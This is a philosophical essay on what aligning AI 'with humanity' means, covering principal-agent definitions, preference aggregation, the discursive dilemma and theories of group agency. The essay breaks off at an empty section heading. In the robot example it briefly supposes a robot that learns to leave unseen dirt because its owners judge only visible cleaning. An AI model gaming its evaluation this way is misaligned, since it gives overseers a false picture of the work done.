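# Can AI be aligned with humanity? Collective agency, preference aggregation and alignment with many people

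## What does it mean to align an AI with humanity?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act in accordance with human intentions or values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who hand their purposes to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers have since worked mostly on how a purpose gets into the machine and what distorts it on the way. They have given less attention to whom Wiener's "we" refers to. It might mean the people in the room, a company's customers, or everyone alive, and these people do not all desire the same things.

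Aligning AI "with humanity" means aligning it with all people, but the usual definitions of alignment fit the case of one AI and one person.

### One AI and one person

Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI A as aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. Christiano compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant may misunderstand H, or fail at the job, and still count as aligned. He deliberately limited the definition to getting an AI to try to do the right thing, leaving aside the separate problem of working out which thing is right. Other definitions take the same form. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) includes one from Russell and Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, that defines alignment as making a system's behaviour congruent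 with the values and goals of its human operator.

So alignment is a relation between two parties, which economists call the principal and the agent. The principal gives the agent a task, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf, as employees do for employers, managers for shareholders, and elected representatives for citizens. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this model to AI. The AI system is the agent, and the principal is the person or group whose goals, instructions or interests it is supposed to serve.

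Philosophers also use "agent" in a more demanding sense, for a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on both with some consistency. This sense matters more for the question about humanity. Christiano's definition implicitly assumes that H is an agent in this sense, because an AI can only try to do what H wants if H wants something. The assumption is easy to overlook when H is a single person, since an ordinary adult meets it.

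Most alignment research considers only one person. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that it aims to align AI with the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator, and that it discusses "one-to-one" rather than "one-to-many" scenarios. They attribute this partly to the technical problems, which are hard even with one person involved. Four years later, in *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) still described the traditional problem as getting a single AI agent to reliably pursue a single person's goals, and said that solving it was arguably not enough. Different people's goals conflict, and an AI that reliably serves its user will do so even if that user is malicious.

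### Putting humanity in the principal's place

People discussing alignment can easily switch from what one person wants to what humanity wants without noticing. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained alignment as an AI trying to do what "you" want it to do. A few sentences later, he gave an example of failure in which an AI wants a great many paperclips in the long run, while "humanity wants human flourishing". The switch makes no difference in this example because hardly anyone wants a world of paperclips, but it needs a justification when people disagree about what they want.

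AI companies name humanity as the beneficiary in their mission statements. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in 2018 that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compares this line with the company's newer wording. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another's interest and can do so even if that person, such as a small child, gives no instructions. That fits the promise in OpenAI's *Charter* to act "in the best interests of humanity". The current version drops the fiduciary metaphor, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by the company's chief executive, still gives the mission as "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Altman also wants democratic processes, and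 not only AI laboratories, to settle the key decisions about AI, but he names no procedure for this.

In these statements the company's principal is humanity, but OpenAI's models have a different principal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models instead follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on the models, and from users. OpenAI's reason is that if it trained models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. Possible harm to other people still limits what the models should do. One aim of the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, is to prevent serious harm "to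 users or others".

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. *Claude's Constitution* names Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users as Claude's principals. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about "humanity as a whole", but that doesn't mean Claude takes direction from humanity.

Both companies declare that they work for humanity, but each builds models that work for the company and its customers. It is an open question whether such models will serve humanity as the companies promise. This question underlies Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct alignment, with an AI's own user or operator, and social alignment, with the wider range of people it affects.

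### A robot with three owners

The difficulty is easier to see in a small case. Ana, Ben and Chloe share a rented flat and have bought a household robot together, each paying a third. On Saturday the robot has time for only one big job. It can cook dinner, do everyone's laundry, or repaint the hallway. In economists' terms, the robot is the agent and the three flatmates are its principals.

Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a preference ordering, a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. Ana and Ben both put dinner first, then laundry, then the hallway. Chloe works on Saturday evenings and would miss the dinner, so she puts laundry first, the hallway second and dinner last.

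An ordering leaves out how much a person prefers one thing to another. A utility function adds this by giving each outcome a number, and the person prefers the option with the highest expected number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites theorems, the most famous by von Neumann and Morgenstern, showing that a utility function can represent someone's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms of rationality. The flatmates' utility functions might look like this.

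| | Dinner | Laundry | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Chloe | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum | 19 | 17 | 9 |

Ana's number for the laundry is exactly halfway between her other two, so she would be as happy with the laundry for certain as with a coin toss between dinner and a painted hallway.

To choose one job based on three people's preferences, the robot needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences or judgements into one collective result. One such rule is majority voting, under which dinner beats each alternative by two votes to one. Another is adding up the utilities. Dinner wins again, but the sum is meaningful only if Ana's 10 and Chloe's 5 are on a common scale, and their separate choices don't guarantee that. The two rules can disagree. If Chloe cared more about clean clothes and her laundry number were 8, the sum would favour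 laundry by 20 to 19, but dinner would still win the vote, because voting ignores how strongly people feel.

The unanimity condition, also called the Pareto condition, requires an aggregation rule to rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y. This requirement seems almost too weak to dispute. All three flatmates prefer laundry to painting the hallway, so a rule that satisfies the condition cannot rank painting the hallway first.

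None of this has much to do with how well the robot works. LaCroix separates three axes along which alignment can fail, and all three failures could happen in the flat. The robot fails on the objectives axis if it has the wrong objective. For example, if its owners judge its cleaning only by the dirt they can see, it may learn to leave the rest. It fails on the information axis if the owners can't tell what it did while they were out. Even if engineers fixed both problems completely, a competent and transparent robot could still cook for Ana and Ben every Saturday while Chloe pays a third of the bill, which is a failure on the principals axis.

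The usual one-person set-up doesn't solve the problem either. If the flatmates register Ben as the user, the robot is aligned with Ben. If all three are users with equal standing, a robot that ran on the October 2025 Model Spec would follow another of that document's rules, that a later instruction replaces an earlier conflicting one at the same level of authority. This rule suits one person who changes her mind, but when three people disagree, the robot would obey whoever spoke last. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters.

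### Three readings of "aligned with humanity"

Aligning the robot with the household, rather than with Ben, could mean at least three different things, and each has a counterpart for humanity.

On the group-agent reading, the household is an agent with its own goals, and the robot should serve those goals. Suppose the flatmates met in January and adopted a written plan to get the whole deposit back when the lease ends and to prioritize repairs until the landlord's inspection, which is next week. A robot that takes the household as its principal would paint the hallway, even though that option has the lowest sum in the table. This choice breaks the unanimity condition, because each of the three flatmates, if asked on Saturday morning, would rather have the laundry done.

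One objection to this example is that Ana, Ben and Chloe presumably still want the deposit, so the hallway might come out ahead if their numbers covered the whole year instead of one Saturday. That may well be right, but then "the household's goal" only summarizes what its three members want over a longer period, and the group plays no part in the explanation. The group-agent reading is distinctive only if a group can hold a goal that its members' individual preferences do not already contain. Theories of group agency try to specify when this happens. The flatmates can at least point to a meeting and a written plan, but it is less obvious what the equivalent would be for humanity.

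On the aggregation reading, "what humanity wants" is shorthand for some combination of what individual people want, much as "the average height of the French" combines individual heights, so it doesn't require a group mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify four assumptions common in alignment research. One is that an AI with several human principals should act to satisfy their aggregate preferences, which they criticise. Gabriel and Ghazavi find the aggregation reading in proposals that draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. They discuss these proposals alongside Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, on which an AI would follow what people would want together if they knew more and thought faster. In the example of the flat, aggregation favours dinner whether preferences are counted as votes or added up.

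On the fair-terms reading, alignment with many people means acting on terms that are fair to each of them, or that each could accept. Chloe objects to dinner because she works every Saturday, so a robot that maximises the sum will give her nothing for as long as she has that job, even though she paid a third of the price. She and the others might all accept a rule that nobody ends up with nothing, which favours laundry this Saturday because its lowest score is 5. They might also accept taking turns. The right job would then depend on whose turn it is, which the table doesn't show.

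As arithmetic, "help the person who does worst" is just another aggregation rule. But aggregation considers only people's utilities, whereas fair terms may also require the robot to consider who paid, who promised what, and who went without last week. Gabriel and Ghazavi lean towards the fair-terms reading. They doubt that evidence and argument will ever bring everyone to agree on a single moral theory, so they think AI systems need principles widely endorsed by the people they affect if some people are not simply to impose their views on the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and give up the idea of a single target for alignment. They would align many AI systems, each with norms that people agree on for that system's role. This position is close to contractualism, which replaces a shared goal with agreed rules.

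Others would not base the core of the target on anyone's goals or consent. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) responds to the argument that alignment with humanity is impossible because people disagree. It proposes a fixed floor of competence within the bounds of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with AI systems adapting to differing values only above that floor. This may be sound advice, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do on Saturday. Dinner, laundry and painting are all lawful and honest, so the choice between them falls in the range the paper leaves to people's differing values.

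The robot should therefore paint, cook or wash clothes that afternoon, depending on what "aligned with the household" means. If it cooks, it has ignored the household's plan on the first reading, done the right thing on the second, and wronged Chloe on the third. An engineer testing it would need to know in advance whether to look up the minutes of the January meeting, survey the flatmates, or ask Chloe what she could put up with. A robot that burned the flat down would be misaligned on all three readings, but the readings differ on everything the flatmates actually argue about.

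The Moral Machine experiment, which Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss, raised a similar problem with real data. Researchers asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Most people preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, and respondents in poorer countries also tended to give more weight to the lives of higher-status people. Programmers of a car for those countries would have a reason to build in that weighting on the aggregation reading, but a strong reason not to on the fair-terms reading, because low-status pedestrians would be at greater risk under the rule and so have good grounds to refuse it.

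## When does a group count as an agent?

A household robot can serve the household's own goals only if a household can have goals. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the most influential account of when a group counts as an agent. Their *Group Agency* (2011) argues that companies, churches and states can be real agents, over and above the people who belong to them.

### What an agent must be able to do

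In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent in the demanding sense: having beliefs, having goals, and being able to act on both. A person who thinks there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it meets all three.

This account is functionalist, meaning that it defines beliefs and goals by what they do, whatever they are made of. Neurons fill these roles in people and animals, and circuits fill them in a robot, the motivating example of an agent in List and Pettit's book. In a company, people fill them by holding meetings, keeping records and carrying out decisions. A company's belief that sales will fall might consist of a forecast the board has adopted, provided the forecast guides what the company orders and whom it hires. List suggests treating group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social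 hardware.

List argues that if our best social science can't do without treating firms and states as agents, we have provisional reason to believe that they are agents, just as we believe in gravity because our best physics can't do without it. Economists explain what firms do by modelling them as rational agents that maximise profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players in the Cold War. On this view, "Microsoft wants higher profits" may be a literal claim about the company, rather than a figure of speech about its managers or shareholders.

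The argument covers only groups whose behaviour is hard to explain without treating the group as one agent. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing, so they don't qualify. Workers on strike act together, but they don't qualify either, because their individual reasons are enough to explain the strike. A group can still count as an agent if its members disagree bitterly about its direction, as long as treating it as one agent helps to explain what it does.

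An agent must also be reasonably consistent. Someone who believes both that the shop is open and that it is closed has no basis for deciding whether to go there. A group has to form consistent views from those of its members, and the obvious way to do that is to vote.

### A hundred tenants and a robot

Suppose the building where Ana, Ben and Chloe live has 100 tenants, who are thinking of buying a shared robot. They all agree that they should buy it if, and only if, it would be useful, safe around children, and affordable. Forty tenants think it meets all three conditions. Of the other sixty, twenty think it would be useless, twenty think it unsafe, and twenty think it too expensive, but each thinks it meets the other two conditions.

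| Tenants | Useful? | Safe? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 20 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 20 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Total "yes" | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Each condition has the support of 80% of the tenants, but only 40% accept all three, so the purchase loses by 60 votes to 40. If the majority decides every question, the tenants as a group hold that the robot is useful, safe and affordable, that they should buy any robot with those qualities, and that they should not buy this one. These views are inconsistent, and no individual tenant holds all of them.

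The objectors are all different people, so they add up to sixty. If the same twenty people had objected to everything, the purchase would have won by 80 to 20. In general, if a share *p* of the group supports each of *k* conditions, the share who accept all of them can be as low as 1 − *k*(1 − *p*), or zero where that number is negative. For example, if 90% of the group supports each of ten conditions, it is possible that nobody accepts all ten.

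A group that decides by majority can endorse every reason for doing something that all its members oppose. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. A majority accepts each condition, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Legal scholars first noticed this kind of problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. Pettit and others generalised it under the name "discursive dilemma".

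Groups can't avoid the dilemma by deciding one question at a time. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier promises bear on the answer whatever the majority now thinks. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that the dilemma will arise for any group that avows purposes. The flatmates face a small version of it, since their January plan to get their deposit back implies a job for Saturday that none of them would now put first.

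### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules other than majority voting fails in the same way.

Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people and a set of propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q". Each person's judgements are complete (for every proposition, the person accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both), and deductively closed (the person accepts whatever follows from what he or she accepts). List and Pettit require three things of an aggregation rule for such judgements:

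- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgements, so if two people swapped all their judgements, the result would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

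According to the theorem, no rule that meets these three conditions always gives the group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

A case with three people shows why. Ana accepts both P and Q, Ben accepts only P, and Chloe accepts only Q. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, with Ben and Chloe supporting the last. Under anonymity and systematicity only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q" because it has rejected the negation, and this contradicts its rejection of P. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so requiring two thirds or unanimity doesn't help.

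The theorem resembles Arrow's theorem on combining preferences, but neither is a trivial consequence of the other, as the companion paper *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared* explains. Mongin (2018) notes that other results soon superseded List and Pettit's, but theirs remains the simplest statement of the problem and shows what a group has to give up to keep its views consistent.

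### Ways out and what they cost

Premise-based voting gives up systematicity. The tenants vote on whether the robot is useful, safe and affordable, and the purchase decision follows logically from the results. They buy it, with consistent reasons, although sixty of them think they shouldn't. In the workplace example, the same procedure imposes a pay sacrifice that every employee opposes, so it can violate the unanimity condition. It also rewards insincere voting, since the forty opponents who think the robot is useful could block the purchase by voting that it isn't.

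The method also requires people to agree on which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that they often disagree. A tenant who is sure the building shouldn't buy the robot could reason backwards and conclude that it must fail one of the conditions. The votes don't show which one, since all three conditions have the same support.

In conclusion-based voting, the tenants vote only on whether to buy the robot. They reject it, so most tenants get the decision they want, but the group has no reasons for its decision. If the price halves next month, nobody can tell from the vote whether the decision still stands, because the tenants as a body never said that the price was the problem. This is a serious drawback for courts, promotion committees and public bodies, which have to justify their decisions to others.

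Delegation gives up anonymity. If the tenants let Chloe decide, the building's judgements will be as consistent as hers, but the other 99 people's judgements won't count. List and Pettit also describe a milder version, in which an official steps in only when the votes conflict and members can appeal. They see something like this in companies, where directors keep the company's commitments coherent and shareholders can revolt.

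Majority voting can also produce consistent group views if members' views converge enough. List showed that it introduces no inconsistency for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's views match that person's and are just as consistent. Discussion may bring people closer to this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

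Finally, the group can require very large majorities. With *k* propositions, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* rules out contradictions. The tenants have four propositions, counting the purchase, so each needs more than 75 votes. Fewer than 25 people can then object to any accepted judgement, so at least one person accepts them all, and a consistent person can't accept a contradiction. Under this rule the tenants agree that the robot is useful, safe and affordable, but neither buying it nor refusing it gets enough votes. List and Pettit expect that most groups using this rule would get nothing done.

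Kornhauser and Sager (2004) put the general point in terms of integrity. In these cases a group can have coherent views about the reasons by voting on them, or about the outcomes by voting on those, but it can't do both, whereas an ideally rational individual could.

### Do groups have minds of their own?

In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that if a group keeps its views consistent, its view on a question can't in general depend only on its members' views on that question. They say that a group's judgements depend on its members' judgements "set-wise" rather than "proposition-wise".

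A second building also has 100 tenants, of whom 40 accept all three conditions and 60 object only to the price. In both buildings, then, 40 tenants favour the purchase and 60 oppose it. But under premise-based voting, the first building buys the robot and the second doesn't, because its tenants vote 60 to 40 that the robot is not affordable. Knowing what every tenant thinks about the purchase is therefore not enough to predict what the building will do.

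In a draft of *Groups with Minds of their Own*, Pettit described such groups as having a way of being minded that is "starkly discontinuous" with their members' minds. That seems too strong for the case of the two buildings. The group's view on the purchase differs from its members' views, but anyone who knew the voting procedure and every tenant's judgements on the four questions could work out both decisions exactly. List and Pettit agree that group agency isn't mysterious, and deny only that one can translate the group's attitudes into its members' attitudes question by question.

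Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the theorem but draws the opposite conclusion from List and Pettit. He takes it to show that a group's intentions can't always be both rational and fixed by a rule such as majority voting. List and Pettit assume that groups are rational and conclude that no such rule fixes their intentions. Flanagan argues that their conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that we can identify what a group intends without using the rule. We can identify a person's intentions by their own testimony, but a group has no first-person testimony to give, so we have to look at how its members voted and apply the rule to their votes. If he is right, the rule does fix the group's intentions, and groups are sometimes irrational.

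A defender of List and Pettit could answer that groups do give testimony, through spokespersons. But we know who speaks for a company only from its rules, which brings us back to Flanagan's point. His objection has less force against groups that revise their views case by case. List and Pettit describe a "straw-vote procedure", in which members who find that their votes conflict then vote on which judgement to revise. Flanagan regards this as one more rule, though one that would make the group rational. He adds that we don't generally use it to ascribe attitudes to groups, and that courts, for example, don't hold a second vote of this kind.

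*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests whether later judges treat the US Supreme Court as a rational agent. Sometimes a majority of the justices agree on an outcome and on a general reason for it, but no majority supports any of the deeper reasons why that general reason applies. According to the paper, later judges who treated the Court as a rational agent should give the deeper reasons as much authority as the general one. The study looked at 14 such decisions and used the AI model GPT-5 to classify later citations as positive, negative or neutral.

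Later judges treated the majority-backed reason more favourably than the leading opinion's deeper reason in 9 of the 14 decisions and less favourably in 3, with 2 ties. They also favoured it over the deeper reason of the justices who agreed only with the result, by 11 to 2 with 1 tie. But they favoured it over both alternatives in only 7 decisions, and the joint test missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.073), so this is weak evidence that judges read the Court as a sum of votes. List and Pettit could also reply that a court which doesn't repair its inconsistencies is failing to act as an agent in those cases. But List gives courts of several judges as an example of group agents, and this reply would weaken that example.

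### Accounts that start from the members

Kirk Ludwig goes further than Flanagan and holds that "we find behind the curtains only individual agents". According to *What Precedent Reveals*, Ludwig explains group decisions through conditional intentions. Each tenant, including the sixty who think the purchase is a mistake, intends to go along with it if the agreed procedure favours it. When the result comes in, all 100 intend to buy the robot, and we don't need to attribute a separate intention to the building. On this view, talk of an institution's intentions is only an analogy, and we have no reason to expect a committee to have a person's rich and coherent set of beliefs. Ludwig writes that its mind "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts".

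This explanation works well for the tenants but is harder to apply to a large company, where most employees have never thought about how the board votes. An individualist can still trace the chain of people who agreed to let others decide for them. Pettit can reply that this level of detail hides the pattern in the company's behaviour, much as a list of firing neurons makes a person's plans hard to see. The disagreement matters less for an AI that takes the building as its principal. On either view, the AI should find out how the tenants agreed to decide and what decision that procedure produced, because surveying them about the purchase would give it the wrong answer.

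Michael Bratman also works only with individual intentions, but his subject is cooperation on a smaller scale. Suppose Ana and Ben decide to paint the hallway themselves. On Bratman's account, they share an intention if each intends that they paint it together, their plans for painting it are compatible, each responds to what the other does and helps where needed, and all this is common knowledge between them. Their plans needn't match in every detail. But if Ana insists on green and Ben insists on white, they aren't cooperating in Bratman's sense, even if the hallway ends up painted. Stephen Butterfill has objected that very young children do things together before they understand other minds well enough to have such intentions.

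Margaret Gilbert holds that a joint commitment makes people a group. Two people who go for a walk together have each shown that they are willing to do so. Each now owes it to the other to carry on, each may rebuke the other for wandering off, and neither can end the commitment alone. Gilbert calls such people a plural subject. Christopher McMahon objects that what she describes comes from accepted authority or some way of making decisions, not from mutual obligations.

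Unlike List and Pettit's conditions, Gilbert's account explains why Ben is entitled to complain if Chloe ignores the January plan. It also gives a more exact answer to whether that plan still stands on Saturday. All three flatmates would privately prefer clean laundry to a painted hallway, but the plan binds them until they tell one another so and agree to drop it. Until then, a robot could be right to paint the hallway even though none of them wants it painted that day.

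### Companies as agents in their own right

Accounts based on everyone's willing participation fit companies poorly, because most employees never agreed to the company's goals and many don't know them. Peter French, who argued in 1979 that a corporation is a moral person, looked instead at its "corporate internal decision structure", which is roughly its lines of authority and the rules that determine which acts count as its own. A manager who signs a contract within her authority commits the company, whatever she privately thinks of the deal. List and Pettit's "organizational structure" plays a similar role, but they pay more attention to how it combines the members' judgements.

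Daniel Dennett's test does not depend on a system's internal structure. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. Taking the intentional stance means predicting what something will do by assuming that it acts on beliefs and goals. Other philosophers have applied the test to firms, which pass it easily. List prefers to treat passing the test as evidence that a firm meets the three conditions, which are what make it an agent. The two approaches could give different answers for a group whose behaviour looks purposeful from outside but which has no internal representation of a goal.

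Whether companies are agents matters partly because it affects who can be held responsible for harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and killed nearly 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness from top to bottom of the ferry company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List, drawing on Pettit, argues that treating the company itself as responsible can close such gaps in responsibility. He admits that the wish to blame someone doesn't show that there is someone to blame. He also holds that a moral agent must meet the three basic conditions for agency and be able to reason about what it ought to do.

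List thinks the same gap opens when an autonomous AI system causes harm even though its makers and operators took due care. He proposes that regulators permit such systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, argues that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous and that liability agreements work only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

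Pettit says that corporate persons are "made, not born", and Townsend asks who makes them. If the members make the group as individuals, it seems to be their tool, but if the group makes itself, it must already have existed. For a company, we can point to the founders and the articles of association, but the question is harder for a group that nobody has organised.

### A company, a crowd and a state

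The accounts agree and disagree on the following conditions.

- The group acts only through its members. All the accounts accept this. A company can't sign a contract, and a state can't go to war, unless particular people do something.
- The members have some connection beyond being in the same place. The accounts agree on this too, so a crowd of strangers waiting to cross a road is not an agent on any of them. If five of the strangers agree to lift a fallen motorcycle off its rider, Gilbert and Bratman count that as acting together, but List and Pettit see joint action without a new agent.
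- The group has a way of reaching decisions when its members disagree. This is central for List and Pettit and for French, and Ludwig needs it for his conditional intentions. Companies have boards and states have legislatures and courts, while the crowd has nothing of the kind.
- The group keeps its decisions consistent over time. List and Pettit require this of an agent. A state that promises lower taxes, higher spending and no new debt is failing as an agent on their account, but on Ludwig's its officials may simply have followed the results of three separate votes.
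- Each member takes part willingly or has made a commitment. Bratman and Gilbert require something like this, which a pair of walkers can easily meet. It excludes many of a state's citizens, who never agreed to anything and include newborn babies. List and Pettit and French need only enough people in the right roles to keep the organisation running.
- The group is an agent in addition to its members. List and Pettit and French say this of companies, and List says it of states as well. On Dennett's test it depends on whether treating the company or state as an agent yields good predictions. Ludwig denies it in every case.

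## Does humanity count as an agent?

Some philosophers treat humanity as an agent, even though nobody founded it and nobody speaks for it the way a government speaks for a state when it signs a treaty. Toby Ord, who writes about threats to humanity's survival, calls it "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time" and compares it to an adolescent who is coming into power while still immature. He thinks humanity can have virtues and vices of its own, such as patience or impatience. Sandberg (2025) defends Ord's idea at length in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*.

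Ord counts the dead and the unborn as part of humanity, but they can't take part in a decision. The case that humanity is an agent is stronger if we count only people who are alive and able to reason. Wringe calls this group "the global collective" in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*.

### What humanity has and what it lacks

A group agent needs a way of reaching decisions when its members disagree, and humanity has none. The closest is the United Nations General Assembly, where every state has one vote regardless of population and most resolutions are not binding. Wringe finds it implausible that the world's population has the decision structure that French looks for in a corporation, or the joint readiness to act that Gilbert looks for in two people walking together. Even Sandberg concedes that humanity's institutions have too little control over what people collectively do,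 because states answer to no higher authority.

Humanity comes closer to having beliefs. On List's account, a belief that billions of people hold, such as that fire burns, is humanity's own only if it guides what humanity does, as an adopted sales forecast guides a company. Sandberg's best example of something similar on a global scale is science, whose routines correct individual researchers' mistakes. He describes environmental concern spreading from scientists who noticed a risk, to activists who publicised it, to organisations that debated it and passed laws and treaties. By the end of that process, a shared belief guides action, but only in the bodies that adopted it, and a government that rejects the science carries on as before.

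Humanity is also inconsistent. Governments promise to cut emissions while the people they govern go on burning coal. That alone doesn't rule out agency, since people and companies contradict themselves too. In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins uses a test from the philosopher Carol Rovane, on which a group becomes an agent once there is a commitment to making its beliefs, preferences and hopes consistent, even if they aren't yet. A company board that has made two incompatible promises has to resolve the conflict. Nobody has that job for humanity, which Collins treats as a clear example of a group that is not an agent.

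Yet she thinks humanity can do things, such as make the Earth uninhabitable, and she argues that this ability belongs to the group. No one person has it, because the outcome depends on how people's actions fit together. I can pollute by flying, for example, only if others sell tickets and fuel. Humanity would also keep the ability if people's roles changed, as when one person can no longer afford to fly and another acquires the means to cut down trees. Finally, the group's ability explains the outcome better than a long list of what each individual can do.

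Collins does require that the outcome not be a fluke. Fifty philosophers can each throw a dart at the bull's-eye, but as a group they aren't able to hit it with every dart, because in most attempts someone would miss.

A group can exercise an ability without deciding to, as when thousands of people wear a path through a forest over the years without ever agreeing to make one. Collins considers three ways humanity might decide something and rejects all of them. First, every human being might decide to halt climate change, but that would be billions of decisions with the same content, each under the control of the person who made it. A majority wouldn't amount to a decision by humanity either, unless humanity already had a rule that majorities decide. Second, people might argue until they all agree, but each of them would still have made up their own mind. Third, people might make conditional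 promises of the form "I will if you will". But if two drivers at a junction each resolve to turn left if the other does, and both turn, we wouldn't say that the pair made a decision.

The remaining condition is that members see themselves as members. Nobody can opt out of human civilisation, so Sandberg doesn't require explicit agreement. He thinks awareness of taking part in a common endeavour makes collective reflection possible. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, makes awareness central to collective agency. On his account, people act together when they know what they are doing as something "we" are doing. Some people think about climate change or nuclear war in this way, but few drivers filling up with petrol think of it as something humanity is doing. Wringe mentions the worry that people may identify with a group by contrasting it with outsiders,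 which humanity doesn't have, but he doubts that identification always has to work that way.

### Can humanity have duties without being an agent?

People often say that humanity must stop climate change, or that it should have started sooner. If humanity has duties, and only agents can have duties, then humanity is an agent. Philosophers have challenged both premises, mostly by discussing much smaller groups.

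In 1970 Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people could be morally responsible for something. Her best-known case is a group of strangers in a subway car who watch one person beat up another. In Schmid's version, the attacker is too strong for any one passenger, but two could stop him. Held argues that the passengers are responsible for failing to act as a group, and that each of them is therefore responsible too. Schmid objects that one passenger might call the police and beg the others for help, but find nobody willing. She has done everything she could and deserves no blame, yet she is still one of the passengers who failed to act as a group. He concludes that if the passengers are jointly aware of what is happening, the failure belongs to all of them together, and the blame falls on those who looked away.

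Strangers on a train can reach this joint awareness by catching one another's eye, but it is hard to see how eight billion people could. Even if they all read about the same disaster, each can know very little about what the others have noticed or are ready to do.

*Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (Petersson, 2007) reports Torbjörn Tännsjö's view that we may treat any set of people as a collective agent whose beliefs and desires are a list, or vector, of its members' beliefs and desires. Humanity then counts as an agent, but so does any other set of people, such as everyone born on a Tuesday. Petersson answers with the discursive dilemma. The hundred tenants who disagree about a robot buy it if they vote on the reasons and reject it if they vote on the purchase, so a list of what each tenant thinks doesn't tell us what they will do as a group. Adding each tenant's opinion about the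 right voting procedure doesn't help, because we would then need a procedure for combining those opinions.

Wringe accepts that humanity is not an agent but argues that it can still have duties. He distinguishes between who has a duty and who we address it to. If small children at a theatre ought to be quiet, we speak to their parents, whose own duty is to keep them quiet. Similarly, one might think that in 1945 the German people had a duty to hold Nazi officials legally liable for their crimes, at a time when no German state could do so. No individual German could do so either, but individuals could help set up a state with courts. In the same way, Wringe thinks humanity could have a duty to meet everyone's basic needs, which would require individuals to organise themselves. Elizabeth Cripps argues similarly about climate change. She holds that greenhouse gas emitters, though unorganised,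 are collectively responsible in a weak sense, and that each has a duty to promote the organisation that could end the harm. Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, adds that people can appropriately feel collective regret about harms that no existing agent could have prevented, provided that they could have formed one.

Collins rejects this, arguing that duties exist to guide action and do so through decisions. We don't make demands of volcanoes or infants, or say that they have duties but are excused from them. Since humanity can't make decisions, in her view it has no duty to halt global warming, even though it is probably able to.

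I find it hard to settle this dispute, but the argument that humanity is an agent because it has duties fails either way. If Wringe is right, humanity can have duties without being an agent, and if Collins is right, it has no duties. An AI could not learn humanity's goals from either view.

### Smallpox, the ozone layer and the pace of AI

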